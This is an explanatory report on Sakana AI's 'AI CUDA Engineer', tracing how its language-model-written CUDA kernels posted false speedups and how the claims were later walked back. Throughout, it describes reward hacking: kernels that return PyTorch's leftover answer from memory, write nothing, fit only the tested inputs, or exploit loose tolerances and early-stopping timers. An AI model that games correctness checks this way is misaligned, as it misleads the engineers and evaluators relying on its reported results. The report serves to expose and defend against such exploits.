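PyTorch code for a neural network usually stores the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, inside the objects that make up its layers. Language models had trouble translating such code directly, so the system first had a model rewrite it as a plain function that takes the weights as inputs. The harness ran both versions on random inputs to check that their outputs matched.

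A model then translated the function into CUDA. The harness compiled the kernel, ran it and compared its output with PyTorch's. If any of this failed, another model call condensed the error message and the first model tried again, for up to ten attempts. With this feedback, o1-preview, a reasoning model from OpenAI, translated 89 of the 100 simplest tasks, compared with 63 without it.

Lange and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini at this step. They credit o1-preview with translating about 91.6 percent of the 250 tasks, against 62.4 percent on KernelBench's public leaderboard. But in their own tables, o1-preview translated only 218 tasks, or 87 percent. The 91.6 percent figure matches the 229 tasks that at least one of the six models translated.

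Sakana also spent more on each task than KernelBench's makers had. It estimated that each kernel took $15 in model fees and less than two hours of running time. Six days before Sakana's announcement, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, had published *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which noted that KernelBench's makers had spent less than $1 per problem. METR thought that this had brought out only a small fraction of what the models could do.

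Most of these first kernels were slow. The median kernel that o1-preview wrote for the simplest tasks ran at 0.43x, less than half PyTorch's speed. Some "translations" contained no new kernel. For ResNet18, a well-known image-recognition network, Lange and colleagues print a C++ program that calls PyTorch's own functions layer by layer. It scored 1.04x, about as expected from running the same kernels with slightly less overhead. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision of the benchmark, lists this practice as a common pattern of reward hacking.

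### Forty attempts per task

The evolutionary search started from a working kernel and generated four candidates in each of ten rounds, for a total of 40 per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the candidates. Sakana did not retrain these models, so any information carried from one round to the next had to be in the prompt.

The prompt contained up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. The printed prompt shows an example kernel with the reasoning behind it, its running time and its "speedup over torch". The system could add profiling data (measurements of how a kernel uses the chip) and general suggestions, such as trying a different block size. The task was sometimes to write a new kernel and sometimes to make small edits to an old one.

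Every few rounds the system also combined kernels, a step Lange and colleagues call crossover. It converted the code of every earlier kernel into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar programs. It sorted the kernels into three clusters, took the fastest from each, and asked a model to merge their ideas.

The search worked as intended in the ResNet18 run. One candidate merged an addition with the next step, which sets negative numbers to zero, so the GPU went through the data only once. Later candidates arranged the GPU's threads to match the two-dimensional shape of an image and moved data into a small, fast memory on the chip. The speedup rose from 1.04x to about 1.4x, and a programmer could check the reason for each gain by reading the code.

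The last part of the system was the "innovation archive", a store of working kernels from all the tasks. For each new task, the system found the tasks with the most similar PyTorch code and put their kernels in the prompt as examples. With these examples, the system translated six of 15 tasks that it had previously failed to translate. Three of those kernels were only as fast as PyTorch, and the other three ran at 0.03x PyTorch's speed or slower.

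### What the harness did with a candidate

The tasks came from KernelBench, which Ouyang and colleagues divide into 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, 50 whole network architectures and 20 "aspirational" tasks that Sakana did not use. All the tasks cover only the forward pass, the calculation a network performs when someone uses it, and not the extra work of training. Each task is a short Python file with the PyTorch code and a function that generates random inputs. The file fixes the input sizes, so repeated test runs change only the input values.

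The harness compiled and checked each candidate in the search as it had the first translation, timed it on an Nvidia H100 and stored the code with its speedup or its error message. The check allowed small differences from PyTorch's output, because a computer can get a slightly different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Every speedup depended on this check, but Lange and colleagues do not say how large a difference they allowed, how many inputs they used, or whether the checking code was KernelBench's or their own.

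Sakana kept KernelBench's tasks "as-is" to simplify comparison. METR had filtered out or modified the lower-quality tasks and added 14 harder ones. Lange and colleagues cite that work and acknowledge that they did not filter theirs. Most of their additions were outside the benchmark itself, such as the conversion step and the evolutionary search. Like KernelBench's makers, they also timed kernels against a second baseline, torch.compile, PyTorch's own tool for speeding up code.

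Going by the printed prompts, the models did not see the harness's code, only its results.

### What Sakana announced

*Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quoted the launch post as claiming kernels with speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported that Sakana also claimed up to a fivefold gain over existing CUDA kernels. Sakana's project page still advertises speedups of 381x for instance normalization, which rescales the values in each channel of an image, and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices.

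The summary figures were far lower than the headline speedups. Sakana counted 186 of the 250 tasks as successes against ordinary PyTorch and 149 against torch.compile. The median speedup was 1.34x over all tasks and 1.52x over the 186. A "success" meant a speedup of at least 1x, so ties counted, and many kernels in the charts are at exactly 1.00x. Some of these probably called the same PyTorch functions as the baseline. Lange and colleagues criticize METR for reporting average speedups, which they think make robustness hard to judge. They used medians themselves, but the headline figure came from the largest speedups. Only five of the 250 tasks reach 10x in the charts of the revised report.

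One of those five is quite believable. Sakana claimed a speedup of about 57x for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, and an earlier KernelBench kernel had already reached 13x. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, so multiplying by it only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. If the diagonal matrix is *N* × *N*, a general routine does *N* times as many multiplications as necessary.

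The lower triangular entry is much harder to believe. A lower triangular matrix has zeros above its diagonal. When two of them are multiplied, the entry in row *i* and column *j* takes *i* − *j* + 1 multiplications if *j* is no greater than *i*, and none otherwise. Over the whole *N* × *N* answer this adds up to

*N*(*N* + 1)(*N* + 2) / 6 ≈ *N*³ / 6

multiplications, against *N*³ for a general routine. Skipping every unnecessary one would make a kernel about six times faster. To reach 147x on large matrices, it would also have to do each remaining multiplication about 25 times faster than a routine that specialists have tuned for years. The main charts of the revised report give this task at most 0.77x, and instance normalization 4.13x.

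Task 18 is an ordinary entry on Lange and colleagues' public leaderboard. It flips two large matrices, so that rows become columns, and multiplies them. The page shows the PyTorch code, the winning kernel, pages of profiling data and the compiler's warnings, one of which contains a file path that identifies the kernel as sample 3 of batch 8. The kernel is carefully written and divides the matrices into tiles, which it loads into fast memory. The best speedup charted for this task is 0.19x, or about five times slower than PyTorch. Lange and colleagues found matrix multiplication hard to improve in general, because PyTorch relies on proprietary routines that were not in the models' training data.

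Sakana also released the archive of 30,615 kernels and counted 17,481 of them as correct. The rest failed to compile or run, or gave wrong answers. The count of correct kernels looks about 1,000 too high. For the 50 network architectures, the table lists 3,271 correct and 2,249 incorrect kernels, but the errors listed beside them add up to 3,271, so the two numbers were probably swapped.

The comparison with KernelBench contains a bigger error. The charts give each task number the same KernelBench score at all three levels. Task 12 scores 13.22x every time, although it is diagonal matrix multiplication at the first level and the image network VGG19 at the third. Someone seems to have reused the first level's scores for the other two, which makes those two comparisons meaningless. A reader could have spotted this without running any code. The speedups over PyTorch don't depend on the KernelBench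 scores.

### How a false score spreads

The AI CUDA Engineer used benchmark results to decide what to show the models next, so wrongly passing a kernel affected the models' later input as well as that kernel's result.

Suppose that after two rounds the best kernels for a task have real speedups of 1.1x, 1.2x and 1.3x. In the third round, a kernel that skips most of the work passes the check and scores 120x. Seven rounds remain, or 28 candidates, and the false kernel can appear in any of their prompts as the last and fastest example. Lange and colleagues chose this ordering so that a model could work out from the examples what makes a kernel faster. In this case, the model could infer that leaving out the calculation does. A real improvement from 1.3x to 1.5x can no longer win. At the end, the system reports the false kernel as its best, and the kernels with real speedups drop out of the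 results even though they were useful.

Crossover makes this more likely because it always takes the fastest kernel in each cluster as a parent. The archive can then spread the trick to other tasks, because it picks examples by how similar their PyTorch code is. Of the 100 single operations, 18 are forms of matrix multiplication, so a false kernel for one could be used as an example for several others.

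Lange and colleagues did not measure this, but one of their experiments suggests how much the examples matter. They ran the search on six tasks, varying the example kernels in the prompt. For lower triangular multiplication, the best speedup was 0.44x with random examples and 1.19x with first-draft kernels from similar tasks. Highly optimized kernels from similar tasks reached only 0.60x, and they suspected that complicated code is harder to adapt. That might limit how easily a false kernel spreads between tasks, though a trick that skips work would presumably be easy to copy.

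Releasing the archive publicly could spread false scores further, because Lange and colleagues proposed using it to train other models, including by reinforcement learning. A kernel counted as "verified" if it had passed the same check that the search had optimized against in up to 40 attempts per task. Training a model to prefer the kernels with the highest speedups would first have taught it to exploit that check.

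### What Sakana had already disclosed about cheating

Lange and colleagues write in the revised report that they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for "exploitative/trivial" code. They also write that they "occasionally discovered" during their experiments that models could exploit weak correctness tests, and they call for careful human review before anyone uses such kernels. It isn't clear whether any of this was in the first version. If the company checked its top kernels before the launch, it is hard to see how it missed the 381x and 147x kernels, since it should have looked at those first.

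Halfacree's article is the best evidence that Sakana knew of some cheating early on. Its original text, written before an update on 24 February, reports that Sakana had thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. That seems very close to the fault that outsiders found. Either Sakana had caught one version of the trick and left the gap open, or it had already amended the launch post before Halfacree read it. The post's old address now shows the later paper by Lange and colleagues on more robust testing, so it can't be used to check which is true. If the launch post included the disclosure on the first day, Sakana published its "verified" archive knowing that at least one kind of wrong kernel had passed its test.

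## How wrong kernels passed the test and looked fast

The best-documented false speedup came from a kernel that returned the answer PyTorch had just computed, which was still in the GPU's memory. Sakana called this "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" in the update reproduced on Scrapbox. It requires no access to the harness and can happen by accident because of the way PyTorch reuses memory. Other kernels were correct only on the test inputs, and some were correct on tasks that required almost no work.

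### An answer left over in memory

PyTorch keeps a pool of GPU memory. When a program no longer needs a result, PyTorch marks its block of memory as free but leaves the old numbers in place, since wiping them would take time and the next user of the block will normally overwrite them. A later request for the same amount of memory often receives the same block. The block for a kernel's output usually comes from torch.empty, a function that supplies memory without clearing it.

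This is normal practice. One of the kernels METR published from its own experiments gets its output block this way, and so does one in Lange and colleagues' later paper on benchmarking. The leftover numbers don't affect the result as long as the kernel writes every entry of its output.

Suppose the task is to multiply two lower triangular matrices. The first has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 3), the second has the rows (4, 0) and (5, 6), and the correct product has the rows (4, 0) and (23, 18).

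1. The harness runs PyTorch, which writes 4, 0, 23, 18 into a block of memory.
2. The harness keeps a copy of the answer elsewhere, and PyTorch frees the block. The four numbers stay where they are.
3. The new kernel calls torch.empty for a block of the same size and gets the same one.
4. The kernel runs but writes nothing.
5. The harness reads the kernel's output, which is 4, 0, 23, 18, and compares it with the copy. Every difference is 0, so the kernel passes. Its running time is the time it takes to launch a program that does nothing.

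Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this pattern among common KernelBench hacks, under the name "No-op kernels with memory reuse" (a no-op is an instruction that does nothing).

Testing on more random inputs does not catch these kernels, because the harness runs PyTorch on each input and leaves a new correct answer in memory each time. A stricter tolerance does not catch them either, because the match is exact. Two kernels that both do the computation usually differ slightly in their rounding, so an exact match is, if anything, a reason for suspicion.

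Like an empty kernel, one that does only part of the work can pass. If a bug made it write only the top row, (4, 0), the bottom row would still hold the old (23, 18). The kernel would pass after half the work, and its code would look like a serious attempt at the task.

The exploit works only if the harness has a second copy of the answer when it makes the comparison, because PyTorch does not reuse a block that is still needed. The harness could have moved the answer to the computer's main memory and released the GPU's copy. Alternatively, PyTorch could have computed the full product and then copied its lower triangle into a new block, leaving the first block free while the second was still in use. With lower triangular inputs, the two blocks hold the same numbers. Sakana has not explained which of these happened.

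### What happened when the kernel ran first

An X user called main_horse tested a kernel that Sakana had advertised as about 150 times faster than PyTorch and found it was about 3 times slower. The kernel was probably the one for lower triangular matrices, which Sakana's project page lists as 147 times faster.

The kernel also gave the right answer only when PyTorch ran first. If the kernel ran first in the small example above, its output block would hold whatever an earlier program had stored there, perhaps zeros. One entry would then be wrong by 23, and the kernel would fail. Swapping the order is an easy test that doesn't require understanding the kernel's code.

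Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, got the same two figures with help from OpenAI's o3-mini. Beyer pasted the kernel into the model, asked what was wrong with it, and received a corrected version that was about 3 times slower than PyTorch. Beyer concluded that the original code was subtly wrong. o3-mini was one of the four models that wrote candidate kernels for the AI CUDA Engineer, so one of the system's own models could find the fault when asked.

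Beyer also pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have made the company stop and think. A kernel doing the same work on inputs of the same size should take about the same time on every run. When the times differ that much, at least one of them reflects something other than the kernel's work.

Sakana gave two accounts of how often the exploit occurred. In the update on X it was "in a number of cases", and in the revised report by Lange and colleagues it was "in a small percentage of cases". Even a very small percentage would have been enough to spoil the headline figures, because the search kept the fastest kernel out of 40 for each task. If one candidate in 1,000 happened to reuse the old answer, the chance of at least one among 40 would be

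1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9 percent,

or about ten of the 250 tasks. Those ten kernels would beat almost any honest competitor, so they would all end up in the results as the best for their task. No model would have to be looking for a loophole.

A harness can close this gap by running the kernel before PyTorch, filling the free memory with junk values, or running the two programs as separate processes. Lange and colleagues write that they made the harness more robust but do not list the changes. Another check, used by the start-up Wafer, runs each kernel several times on the same input and requires identical outputs. This catches kernels that fail silently and return different garbage each time, but a kernel that picked up the same leftover answer on every run would probably pass.

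### Errors smaller than the tolerance

A wrong kernel can also pass when the correct outputs are so small that the test would accept zeros in their place. According to METR, KernelBench accepts an output if it is within 0.01 of the reference. This tolerance is absolute, so it is the same whether the correct value is 500 or 0.0005.

Softmax, one of KernelBench's single operations, shows the problem. It turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, by the formula

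softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

When the list is long, every output is tiny. For 4,096 random inputs between 0 and 1, the denominator is about 7,040, so the outputs range from about 0.00014 to 0.00039. A kernel that returns only zeros is therefore off by at most 0.00039, about 25 times less than the tolerance.

| What the kernel returns | Largest error | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.00001 |
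|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | about 0.0004 | passes | fails |
| 0.005 everywhere | about 0.005 | passes | fails |
| PyTorch's leftover answer | 0 | passes | passes |

Lange and colleagues use the stricter tolerance in their later system. They have not said which tolerance the AI CUDA Engineer used in February 2025, so the published reports don't show how many of its kernels benefited from this gap. The later paper does list softmax as a contaminated task, meaning a kernel can score a high speedup on it without being useful.

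METR handled the problem by removing every task whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab preferred to repair such tasks where it could. For example, some loss functions in the original benchmark multiplied their inputs by numbers that shrank the outputs to almost zero.

### Kernels that fit only the tested inputs

Some kernels give correct answers on every test input but wrong answers on others. One of METR's examples of a bad task is relu(x − 2). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if every test input is between 0 and 1, x − 2 is always negative and the output is always zero. A kernel that only writes zeros would pass this test, but it would be wrong for an input of 5, where the answer should be 3.

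The trick can also work when the correct output is not zero. Another KernelBench task computes mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between two lists. If both lists contain a million random numbers from the standard normal distribution (the usual bell curve), the result is almost always between 1.99 and 2.01. A kernel that returns 2 without reading its input would therefore nearly always pass with a tolerance of 0.01. METR noticed that the outputs of loss functions and averages vary less as their inputs grow, and it removed tasks whose outputs hardly changed between random draws. Where it could, it varied the network's weights instead, so that a stored answer would no longer match.

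More varied inputs expose many of these kernels. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab added a function that draws from several distributions, some of which produce extreme values. One of them, the lognormal, would put about a quarter of the inputs above 2 in the relu(x − 2) task. The benchmark still uses the standard normal by default, so testers have to choose the new function.

Testing at a fixed input size also hides faults. The kernel for diagonal matrices that Lange and colleagues print in their later paper divides the matrix into tiles of 8 rows and 128 columns. Where a tile extends past the right-hand edge, the code, as printed, still writes zeros, and they land in memory at the start of the next row. A matrix with 4,096 columns fits exactly into 32 tiles, so this doesn't happen. A matrix with 1,000 columns needs eight tiles, which cover 1,024 columns. The 24 extra positions in each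 row then overlap the first 24 entries of the row below, and the final value there depends on whether the zero or the correct number is written last. KernelBench tests each task at only one size, presumably one that fits these tiles. Lange and colleagues chose this kernel to illustrate a different fault and do not mention this one.

A kernel can give correct answers at every size but be less of an improvement in speed at some of them. Lange and colleagues found that their later kernels for layer normalization and a small linear layer lost speed at sizes not used in the search, while a kernel for a block of the ResNet image network kept its advantage. This might not matter to a programmer who always uses one size, but the advertised speedup would mislead anyone else.

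### Correct answers to tasks that need little work

The two example kernels in the later paper by Lange and colleagues have speedups of 51.159x and 123.603x. Both give correct answers to the task as written, at least at the tested size, and neither relies on leftover memory. The speedups are misleading because of the baselines used to calculate them.

The 51x kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one, which only requires scaling each row of the ordinary matrix. If the diagonal is (2, 3) and the other matrix has the rows (1, 4) and (5, 6), the answer has the rows (2, 8) and (15, 18). The kernel does only the four multiplications needed, while the baseline treats the diagonal matrix as a full one and also multiplies by all its zeros. One line of ordinary PyTorch could avoid this waste, so the 51x speedup mostly reflects how inefficient the baseline was.

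The shortcut still has some value. PyTorch's automatic optimizer, torch.compile, had not found it, since Lange and colleagues wrote in the revised February report that their kernel was 58 times faster than the compiled version too. A tool that finds and removes such waste would help people who write careless code. It would do little for engineers whose code is already efficient, who were the people most likely to be excited by claims of 10x to 100x speedups.

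The task for the 124x kernel starts with a large three-dimensional convolution, a computationally heavy operation that combines neighboring values. It then averages the result down to one channel, adds a constant, and applies a softmax across that single channel. A softmax over a single value x is exp(x) / exp(x) = 1 for any x. The remaining steps take the hyperbolic tangent of 1, which is about 0.76, and multiply it by a fixed factor, so every entry of the output is the same constant whatever the input. The kernel writes that constant, with the code comment that a softmax over a single value is "always 1.0".

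The fault is in the task, which requires a large calculation and then discards the result. Lange and colleagues describe the fault as a kernel that "hardcodes" the value 1.0, which makes it sound as if the kernel memorized a test answer, but it would be correct for any ordinary input.

The printed kernel also contains the whole convolution, in six nested loops. It calculates the average, adds the constant and then never uses the result. Compilers usually delete calculations that nothing uses, which presumably explains the kernel's speed. The code would look like a complete implementation to someone skimming it.

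Other tasks in the benchmark had the same weakness. One applied a group normalization, which shifts each group of values so that it averages zero, and then averaged everything, so the answer barely depended on the input. Another multiplied matrices, summed each row to one number and then took the maximum, the average and two "log-sum-exps" of that number, none of which changes it. The revised February report lists speedups of 84.67x and 21.08x for these two tasks. Four of the 11 kernels highlighted in its tables, including the kernels for these two tasks, are more than 10 times faster than ordinary PyTorch, and the later paper lists the tasks for all four as contaminated. As far as anyone knows, the highlighted kernels in the corrected report were free of the memory exploit, but the largest speedups still depended on weak tasks.

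People disagree about which of these tasks a benchmark should exclude. METR removed tasks that reduce to a constant, such as the average of a softmax, which is always 1 divided by the number of values. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab kept some of the redundant operations that METR had flagged, arguing that real programs contain them too. But it changed tasks whose operations canceled each other out, including those with a softmax after a global average.

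Lange and colleagues list 88 of the 200 single operations and short sequences as contaminated, many more than METR does. Only 26 of the 88 failed a measured check, such as whether the output changes with the input. The other 62 were listed only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the baseline inefficient. That judgment is clearly right for the diagonal matrix, but the standard is loose, and some of the 62 tasks may be good tests.

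### Timers that stop too early

A kernel can also do all of the work correctly and still get a false speedup if the harness times it wrongly. The computer's main processor (the CPU) queues work for the GPU and moves on without waiting for it, so the harness must wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer. CUDA allows several such queues, called streams. If the kernel's work is in one stream and the harness waits only for another, the timer stops too soon.

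Suppose the baseline takes 12 milliseconds and the kernel takes 16, but queueing the kernel's work takes only 0.1. A harness that times only the queueing records a 120x speedup (12 ÷ 0.1), when the true figure is 0.75x. If the harness reads the output after the GPU has finished, the output is correct, so comparing outputs would not reveal the problem. METR threw out 17 solutions that used streams because it could not time them reliably. That doesn't mean all 17 were slow, or that the models used streams to fool the timer.

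The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists faulty synchronization among common hacks. It also lists programs that contain a real CUDA kernel but never call it, and get the answer from a simpler routine. Such a program's output is correct and its running time is genuine, but that time measures the simpler routine, not the kernel.

Very short tasks cause a milder problem. Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds no matter how little work it does, and dozens of KernelBench's simpler tasks took only microseconds in total. The original ReLU task ran for 0.013 milliseconds, so launch overhead may have made up much of its measured time, and a much better kernel would hardly have improved the score. The revised benchmark uses larger inputs, which raised that task's time to 6.97 milliseconds.

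### What METR had found six days earlier

METR had already run into most of these problems when it published its study on 14 February 2025. It removed 45 of the 250 tasks, though Lange and colleagues later gave the number as about 40 and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab as 43. METR warned that some of the remaining tasks probably had flaws it had missed.

METR also described the memory exploit, after its staff inspected the models' solutions and found one result that was "way too fast". They believed that torch.empty had given the kernel the same memory that the correct reference solution had used, so the kernel got the answer "for free". Outsiders made much the same diagnosis of Sakana's kernel a week later. METR's system also searched by keeping the best of many attempts, up to 300 per task for most models, so it had many chances to hit the same fault. Unlike Sakana, METR investigated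 the suspiciously good score before publishing it.

METR's filters mostly tested whether outputs were too small, too uniform or too independent of the input, so they would have missed some flawed tasks. By the later paper's checks, for example, the only problem with the diagonal matrix task is a wasteful baseline. METR separately acknowledged that KernelBench's baselines were naive PyTorch code, which made the benchmark easier than real kernel engineering. The highest speedup on any of METR's remaining tasks was 30x.

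METR's summary figure was also less sensitive to a single false score. It used the geometric mean, which multiplies the speedups together and takes the root. For nine tasks at 1.5x and one false score of 120x, the geometric mean is

(1.5⁹ × 120)^(1/10) ≈ 2.3x.

That is far below the ordinary average of about 13x but still well above the median of 1.5x.

### The speed limit of the chip

Some false claims can be ruled out with a calculator. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's guidance is to work out the least time that the chip could possibly need for a task and to distrust any kernel that beats it. Its example is the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100, the chip that Sakana used. The calculation takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. The chip can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second, so the arithmetic alone takes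 at least

137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds.

Reading both matrices and writing the answer moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at the memory's top speed. The transfers can overlap with the arithmetic, so the minimum time is the longer of the two, 0.138 milliseconds. Real kernels take longer, and the lab advises a closer look at any that comes near this limit.

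The chip's maximum speed limits how much faster a kernel can be. If PyTorch's routine takes twice the minimum time, a kernel that does the same arithmetic can be at most twice as fast. For lower triangular matrices, a kernel can skip about five-sixths of the multiplications, which raises the limit to about 12x. A 150x speedup would require the chip to run far beyond its maximum speed. Tri Dao, who created FlashAttention, raised a similar objection on X after the launch and reportedly put Sakana's results at about 30 times the theoretical maximum.

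However, the limit only catches impossible speedups. It would miss a kernel that skipped half of the work and scored 1.8x, along with most other faults that produce small gains, because the chip can reach those speeds. It also doesn't help judge the 124x kernel, because that kernel's task only requires filling a block of memory with one number. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand even after it passes every automatic check, because when the lab fixes one exploit, "new ones emerge, often even harder to detect".

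## How the claim was withdrawn and what was left of it

Sakana AI apologized on X two days after the launch and edited its report without changing the date. It did not list the speedups it was withdrawing. Seven months later it published a different paper with new results. The claim of 10x to 100x speedups no longer appears on the company's main page, but some of the numbers behind it are still online.

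### From launch to apology

The launch was on 20 February 2025, and by the next day the criticism in Japan was harsh. Scrapbox reproduces a post of 21 February by the AI researcher Shane Gu, who complained that Sakana had made a big announcement without running even intuitive tests. Another X user, Kyo Takano, defended the company, guessing that the harness had treated matching outputs as proof of matching calculations and that such a flaw shows up only in hindsight. His explanation of the fault was a good guess, but hindsight is a weaker excuse because METR had caught the same fault in its own experiments before publishing.

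Scrapbox dates the apology to 22 February. "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers," Sakana wrote. The company said the system had found a way to "cheat", gave the memory exploit as an example, and said the system could also find "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks". Sakana had since hardened the harness "to eliminate many of such loopholes". It was revising the paper and the results, and promised the revision "soon".

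The post did not mention any particular speedup, but David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, gave a range in an interview with Nikkei Asia. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said that preliminary results put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which is a speedup of 1.1x to 2x.

### Whether this was a retraction

A journal or conference normally retracts a paper by marking it as unreliable and keeping that notice attached. Sakana published the February report itself, so no journal or conference could retract it. The company could have attached its own notice, but the revised report has the same title as the original and no notice at the front.

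The paper's abstract still claims a median speedup of 1.52x on 186 tasks and gains of at least 50x on diagonal matrix multiplication and "fused 3D convolutions". It also still describes the 17,000 kernels in the archive as verified. Lange and colleagues discuss the cheating on page 22, as one of five items in a list of challenges. They write that they made the harness more robust "to eliminate such loopholes", whereas on X they had said "many" such loopholes.

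The launch post's address now shows only the title and abstract of the September paper by Lange and colleagues, so readers who follow an old link see no mention of the February claims or the apology.

Sakana handled its claims in different ways, so "retraction" does not accurately describe what it did. It withdrew the headline claim in practice, by apologizing and replacing the page. It corrected the speedups for lower triangular matrices and instance normalization in the revised report, but not on the project page. It left the claims of 50x or more in place, then undermined them in September, when Lange and colleagues used a diagonal matrix kernel and a fused 3D convolution kernel as their two printed examples of cheating. The revised report highlights eight kernels from KernelBench's first two levels, and six of them are for tasks that the September paper lists as contaminated.

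The archive also stayed online. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used a copy downloaded in March 2026 as a comparison and took Sakana's recorded speedups as given. The researchers first had a language model review the fastest kernel for each task, and moved on to the next fastest if the kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch's own functions. Anyone else who uses the archive needs to take the same precaution.

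### The September paper

Lange and colleagues posted *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* on 16 September 2025. They had updated the system with newer models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and cut the estimated cost per kernel from $15 to $5. The average speedup was 3.13x on the 200 KernelBench tasks that consist of single operations or short sequences, but it fell to 1.49x when they removed the 88 contaminated tasks.

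If both averages give every task equal weight, the removed tasks must have averaged

(200 × 3.13 − 112 × 1.49) / 88 ≈ 5.2x.

A few extreme kernels probably account for much of this. The two printed examples, at 51x and 124x, would add about 0.87 to the average over 200 tasks if they came from the same run.

The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x measures how much weak tasks inflate a score, not how much the memory exploit had inflated the original one. It is not a correction of the February results, because the models, the harness and the set of tasks had all changed, and Lange and colleagues now reported an average where they had earlier preferred medians.

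Lange and colleagues used five criteria to find contaminated tasks, which they adapted from METR's. A task had to fail only one of them.

| Reason for removing a task | Tasks flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Every output lies between −0.01 and 0.01 | 9 |
| Outputs barely change (standard deviation below 0.01) when the random weights and inputs change | 19 |
| Outputs are nearly uniform along a dimension | 26 |
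| Outputs change by less than 0.01 when the random inputs change | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the PyTorch baseline wasteful | 74 |

Many tasks failed several of these criteria. Every task that failed any of the four measured criteria failed the one on uniform outputs, so the other three added no tasks to the list.

Some of the language model's judgments are doubtful. It flagged the task of multiplying two flipped matrices, although flipping a matrix adds no multiplications, and the best kernel charted for that task in February reached only 0.19x. If the September kernel was as slow, removing the task raised the average. Sakana's list also omits some tasks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* excludes two second-level tasks, numbers 24 and 80, because their specifications allow unintended shortcuts, but Sakana's list includes only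 number 80. Instance normalization, which Sakana had advertised at 381x, isn't on the list either. The fault there must have been in the kernel or the harness, which filtering tasks can't reveal.

### robust-kbench

Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which is much smaller than KernelBench. Its nine operations come from networks that people use: a small network that reads handwritten digits, the ResNet image network, and Transformer language models such as Llama. Choosing ordinary operations by hand avoids most of the odd tasks that made KernelBench easy to exploit.

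A kernel counts as correct only if its output matches PyTorch's, with a tolerance of 0.00001, across several input sizes, weight initializations and random seeds. For one linear layer, the printed settings include batches of 64 and 4 examples, 128 and 4,096 input features, and 10 and 4,096 output features.

The benchmark also covers backward passes, which compute how each weight should change during training. The February system had written only forward kernels.

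The harness times a kernel by running it 25 times as a warm-up and then averaging the times of 2,000 further runs. Lange and colleagues repeated the measurements with other timing methods and found that the overall pattern stayed the same but the size of the speedups changed.

They report forward-pass speedups of up to 2.5x, which is hard to reconcile with their own table of final kernels. On the H100, the chip used in February, four of the eight forward kernels exceed 2.5x and the median is 2.57x, so 2.5x looks more like a typical result than a maximum. Two of the eight were no faster, a Llama feedforward block at 1.00x and a cross-entropy loss function at 0.91x. The four backward kernels ranged from 0.97x to 1.20x.

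The table's largest gain over ordinary PyTorch is 12.52x, for layer normalization, but the same kernel reaches only 0.18x against torch.compile. Lange and colleagues write elsewhere that they report this kernel's speedup over the compiled version, so the two entries may be swapped. Either way, the kernel is more than five times slower than one of PyTorch's two versions. By these figures, the two versions also differ in speed by a factor of about 70 (12.52 ÷ 0.18). Such a large gap for a common operation suggests that at least one of the baselines includes something other than the calculation, such as launch overhead. The new harness checks kernels far more strictly than the old one, but a speedup still depends on the baseline.

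The gains also varied with the hardware. The ResNet kernel's speedup fell from 2.49x on the H100 to 1.34x on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On cross-entropy, a simpler method beat the full system. Lange and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 40 kernels and kept the best, which reached 1.83x, twice the full system's result.

Input size remained a weakness because the harness checks correctness at several sizes but the search optimized speed at only one. Lange and colleagues tried three kernels at other sizes, and two lost speed. They also found that telling the models the input size could make the kernels faster, which helps someone who needs only that size but encourages specialization. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) withholds exact sizes from the model, though it accepts kernels that specialize in the tested size as legitimate engineering.

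### The language-model verifiers

Compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, so Lange and colleagues added a faster check before compilation. In each round the models write eight kernels, and three language-model verifiers check the code. One predicts whether it will compile, one looks for memory errors and one looks for wrong numbers. Each votes yes or no, and the four kernels with the most yes votes go on to the GPU. With the verifiers, the share of valid forward kernels rose from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent.

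The verifiers were right 82 percent of the time on compilation, 80 percent on memory and 73 percent on numerical errors. Each figure comes from only 30 kernels, in a balanced set where guessing would score about 50 percent. With a sample that small, a measured 73 percent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 56 to 86 percent. The figures probably also overstate accuracy, because another model had spent up to 20 rounds rewriting the verifiers' prompts to do well on such a set. However, Lange and colleagues tested the finished prompts on about 20 new kernels and report that they still performed well.

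These verifiers save time, but they only rank the candidates and are not a guard against cheating. Four of the eight kernels go forward even if the verifiers reject all eight, and every kernel still has to pass the GPU tests. None of the three printed prompts includes an instruction to check whether a kernel skips the work or exploits the benchmark.

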